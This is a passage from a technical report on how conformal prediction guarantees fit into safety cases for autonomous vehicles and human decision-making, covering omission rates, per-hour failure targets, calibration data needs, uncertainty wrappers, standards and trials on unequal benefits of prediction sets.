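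### From an omitted label to an accident

A prediction set that contains every class always covers the true one, but it doesn't help the vehicle's planner, the software that decides when to brake, distinguish a wheelchair user from a parked car. If the planner slows down for every set that contains "wheelchair user", it will slow down for many cars. If it ignores that label in large sets, coverage in those sets provides no protection. The safety case therefore has to state how the planner responds to each kind of set and how often it has to do so.

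Large sets can still be useful as warnings. Kläs and colleagues count a component's error as a safety violation only if the component fails to mark its output as possibly wrong. After a warning, the vehicle could slow down, ask the driver to take over or switch to a simpler algorithm that engineers have proven safe.

A prediction set that omits the true class need not cause an accident. Burton describes a chain in which limited training data leave a weakness in the model, a certain input exposes the weakness, and the model makes an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing doesn't compensate for it and the system can act unsafely. For example, if the set for a wheelchair user is {pedestrian}, the vehicle may still brake correctly. A set that includes the true class can also lead to the wrong action. If the planner receives {car, wheelchair user}, it may treat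 the object as a car and plan for it to move out of the way.

The probability of an unsafe action is therefore a sum of two parts:

P(unsafe) = P(omission) · P(unsafe | omission) + P(covered) · P(unsafe | covered).

The guarantee limits only the probability that the prediction set omits the true label. Suppose that probability is 1%, and that the vehicle acts unsafely after 10% of omissions and in 0.2% of encounters where the set contains the true label. Then 0.1% of all encounters involve an omission followed by an unsafe action, and about 0.2% involve an unsafe action even though the set contained the true label. About two-thirds of unsafe actions are therefore of the second kind, and halving the omission rate would prevent only about a sixth of the total.

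The requirement may also need more detail than a class label can provide. Burton gives the example "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers have to specify who counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the person can be, and how many consecutive errors the vehicle can tolerate. A 1% omission rate could mean rare, scattered errors, or it could mean omitting the label every time for 1% of wheelchair users, perhaps because they use an unusual reclining chair. If the developer didn't declare reclining chairs as a group, these people have no guarantee of their own, and any of them who passes the same vehicles every morning is at risk each time.

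### From encounters to hours

Safety targets for vehicles are often stated as failures per unit of time. According to Kläs and colleagues, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 sets a target failure rate for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a target probability of failure for functions that run only on demand, such as a manual emergency shutdown. A conformal guarantee limits the probability of failure per encounter, so the developer has to multiply it by the number of encounters per hour to compare it with a target failure rate.

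If a vehicle meets 100 wheelchair users in 1,000 hours of driving, a 1% omission rate means one expected omission in that time. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 1,000 hours a year would then have 10,000 expected omissions a year.

Kläs and colleagues use a stricter limit in their example of a system that recognises stop signs, which may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. They chose this number for illustration, not from a standard. If the same limit applied to wheelchair users, it would allow one omission per 5,000 hours, and the 1% guarantee would permit five times that rate.

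The permitted omission rate also depends on how many omissions are caught by other safeguards, such as a radar that triggers the brakes. The table assumes 100 encounters per 1,000 hours and, for simplicity, no unsafe actions after covered encounters. The last column gives the minimum number of calibration encounters needed for 95% confidence.

| Permitted unsafe events | Omissions caught by other safeguards | Highest permitted omission rate | Encounters needed |
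|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | None | 1% | 299 |
| 1 per 5,000 hours | None | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 1 per million hours | None | 0.001% | About 300,000 |
| 1 per million hours | 99% | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The large data saving in the last row almost disappears because the developer also has to show that the safeguards catch 99% of omissions. Showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 299 omissions, all of them caught. At an omission rate of 0.1%, collecting that many takes about 299,000 encounters.

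The developer can avoid this problem by testing the radar on all wheelchair users, not only those the camera system missed. Showing that the radar misses at most 1% of them takes only 299 encounters. But multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the radar and the camera fail independently, and heavy rain could impair both. The developer can also create omissions, for example by deleting the label on a test track, and observe what the vehicle does. This is cheaper, but artificial omissions may be easier to catch than real ones.

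The number of encounters per hour can also change after deployment. In the earlier hospital district example, the class guarantee still holds, but wheelchair users are 20 times as common. If the vehicle meets as many road users per hour as before, the expected rate rises to one omission every 50 hours. A per-hour claim therefore needs a limit on the encounter rate as well as the omission rate.

### The same arithmetic in a test

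A developer can also make a claim about omissions without conformal prediction, by fixing the detector's threshold and counting its misses in a test. Kläs and colleagues do this for the stop-sign system. They assume a test set of 100,000 images that all show stop signs, and require 99.99% confidence that the system misses at most 0.2% of signs. A system with a miss rate of exactly 0.2% would miss 200 signs on average. To reach the required confidence, the system must miss fewer than 149.

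Conformal calibration with the same data, limit and confidence level would set the threshold so that about 149 of the signs score above it. Both methods use the same binomial formula, but only the fixed detector can fail the test. A developer who fixes the permitted number of misses and then loosens the detector's threshold step by step until it passes has in effect done conformal calibration by hand. The resulting bound is just as valid, provided they change nothing else in the model between attempts.

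Conformal calibration thus chooses a threshold but adds no evidence about rare cases. If the data include only 50 wheelchair users, either method has only those 50 examples to draw on for that group. The coverage guarantee holds even when the scores are random, so an assessor still has to check the size of the prediction sets or the number of false alarms.

### Combining a test with other evidence

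The stop-sign test assumes perfect labels and a system that never operates outside the test conditions. Kläs and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time and calculate how low the failure rate in the test must be. The table shows the highest upper bound on that rate that meets the overall limit of 0.2%.

| Evidence in the argument | With perfect labels | With 0.1% label errors |
|---|---|---|
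| Test only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also: 0.05% of use is outside the stated conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also: the system notices at least 30% of its own failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also: the system recognises 49.5% of use outside the conditions | 0.25% | 0.15% |

They assume that the system always fails when used outside the stated conditions, which in the example are public streets in Germany, because no test can represent everything that might happen outside them. But the developer can use fleet data and expert judgement to estimate how often such use occurs. The same calculation works for a conformal guarantee. If the omission rate is 1% within the stated conditions and 0.5% of encounters take place in snow, which the conditions exclude, the overall rate is at most 1.5%.

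The 49.5% in the last row comes from satellite positioning. Half of the use outside the conditions occurs abroad, and the vehicle detects 99% of that from its location. Kläs and colleagues recommend using more sophisticated detectors of unusual images, but do not count them in the calculation. They see no sound way to measure how many unfamiliar situations these detectors catch, since nobody has a representative sample of such situations.

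Even with perfect labels, the argument would be hard to repeat for a rare class. The 30% in the third row is a lower bound based on about 200 failures, of which the system noticed 85. With a 90% coverage target, fifty wheelchair users yield at most four omissions. If the system noticed all four, the developer could be 95% confident only that it notices at least 47% of omissions. If it noticed only two of them, the bound would be about 10%.

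Label errors also make the test stricter. The test allows up to 148 missed signs if the labels are perfect, but only 63 if 0.1% of them are wrong. The developer may gain more by having a second person check the labels than by collecting more images.

Kläs and colleagues place this calculation in one branch of a larger safety case. In the other branch, the developer has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer who meets a 10% omission limit but could cheaply reach 2% with a better camera would satisfy only the first branch.

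Burton is more sceptical about measured failure rates. Nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations in road traffic, so any measured rate only approximates the rate in use. Burton thinks direct measurement will typically not be enough, and that the developer also has to investigate why the model fails and how well the system compensates. For wheelchair users, the developer could examine every omission in the calibration set to see whether the cases share a feature, such as a low seat or a dark background. If they do, the developer can declare a new group, but has to calibrate it with fresh data.

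*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a target for the whole system, which could be the performance of a human or of an existing system without AI. It then uses fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into accidents, to derive a limit for each component. For a classifier, the limit applies to the probability of misclassifying a random input, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in operation.

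This measure has the same weakness as marginal coverage, since errors on a rare class hardly affect it. To avoid this, a developer could derive a separate limit for each class from the fault tree and meet these limits with class-conditional calibration. Dong and colleagues also want evidence of robustness, meaning that small changes to an image rarely change the output. A coverage guarantee accounts for such changes only at the rate they occur in the calibration data, so it does not protect against someone who alters images deliberately.

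### Uncertainty wrappers and standards

An uncertainty wrapper is another way to attach a statistical guarantee to an existing model. It leaves the model's single answer unchanged and adds an estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. To make this estimate, it can sort situations with a decision tree, using information from outside the model, such as a rain sensor reading. If the model was wrong on 5 of 200 test images from rainy nights, the wrapper could report with 95% confidence that the model's error rate on rainy nights is at most about 5%.

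*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, combining the methods worked best. The resulting sets adapted more to the difficulty of each case and had more even coverage across conditions.

The wrapper's estimate may be easier for a planner to use, because it applies to the answer the planner has just received. But like calibration by predicted class, a wrapper alone doesn't limit errors on a rare class. The error rate for the answer "car" could be low even if the model mistook every wheelchair user for a car. A safety case may therefore need both an error estimate for each answer and a coverage guarantee for each true class.

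Standards bodies have begun to address uncertainty estimates. DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), a German specification, includes requirements on statistical confidence and calibration. One of its two worked examples is traffic-sign recognition with an uncertainty wrapper. Kläs, who helped develop wrappers, was deputy chairman of the project, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. None of the specification's headings mentions conformal prediction. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a proposal for an international specification, argues that other AI standards don't cover uncertainty quantification in detail, but it doesn't mention conformal prediction.

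EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, but its summary of the proposal mentions no particular statistical method. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* describes its work as paving the way for certification, but regulators need not agree. A developer who relies on a conformal guarantee should therefore expect to justify the method as well as the numbers.

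### When a person makes the decision

In medicine and many other fields, a person uses the prediction set to make the decision. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in which people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. A safety case also has to address whether the sets help some groups more than others.

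Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 paid participants. Each did one of three tasks: recognising a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, an occupation from a short biography, or an emotion from a voice recording. The groups were four age categories for the photographs and two genders for the other tasks. Some participants saw no prediction sets. The others saw sets built with a shared threshold, a separate threshold for each group, or a method that fixes the average set size. All three methods aimed for 90% coverage.

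The researchers measured the benefit to a group as the odds of a right answer with prediction sets divided by the odds without them. The last column of the table shows the benefit to the most-helped group divided by the benefit to the least-helped one, so 1.00 would mean all groups benefited equally. The coverage gap is in percentage points and the size gap is in labels.

| Task | Prediction sets | Coverage gap | Size gap | Ratio of benefits |
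|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Shared threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate thresholds | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Fixed average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Shared threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate thresholds | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Fixed average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Shared threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
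| Voices | Separate thresholds | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Voices | Fixed average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal than a shared threshold did, but made the benefits less equal. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower with separately calibrated sets than with no sets, though this drop was not statistically significant.

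Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. Groups that are harder for the model to classify need larger sets to reach 90% coverage, and larger sets help people less. They therefore recommend equalizing set sizes across groups rather than coverage. The results on the biographies don't fit this explanation. With the fixed-average method, set sizes for men and women differed by only 0.01 labels, yet the benefits were as unequal as with separate thresholds.

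The ratios are also uncertain. Several of the underlying benefits were not statistically significant, and choosing the most extreme of four age groups tends to exaggerate a difference. The strongest evidence is that the result was in the same direction in all three tasks.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, replaced the human participants with AI models to compare more methods. Cresswell co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check. The AI models reproduced the order of the two methods in all three tasks, but not the size of the differences. In the voice task, for example, separate thresholds helped the most-helped group 79% more than the least-helped one, compared with 28% in the human trial.

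Liu and colleagues then compared five conformal methods on these tasks and a fourth, predicting income brackets. In each task, methods with more equal set sizes tended to have more equal benefits, while methods with more equal coverage tended to have less equal benefits. Each trend rests on only five methods and one split of the data, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured only correlations. They advise against separate thresholds for demographic groups and recommend clustering classes with similar scores, Ding and colleagues' method described earlier, because it combined fairly equal benefits with a clear gain in accuracy.

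*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty, that the connection between a coverage guarantee and a decision maker's goals is unclear. The trials counted every wrong answer equally, but a doctor who reads CT scans would much rather investigate a harmless finding than overlook a haemorrhage. For that doctor, a longer list that includes the haemorrhage may be better than a short one that omits it, even if the longer list lowers the share of right answers.

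Equal set sizes also don't guarantee coverage for the difficult group. In the photograph task, the shared threshold produced much more equal set sizes than separate thresholds, but coverage differed by 11.4 percentage points between age groups. If the labels missing from the sets were dangerous diagnoses, a developer could hardly defend the shared threshold as the safer choice. The developer could instead keep the coverage guarantee for each group and run a trial with the people who will use the sets, counting dangerous mistakes separately in each group.
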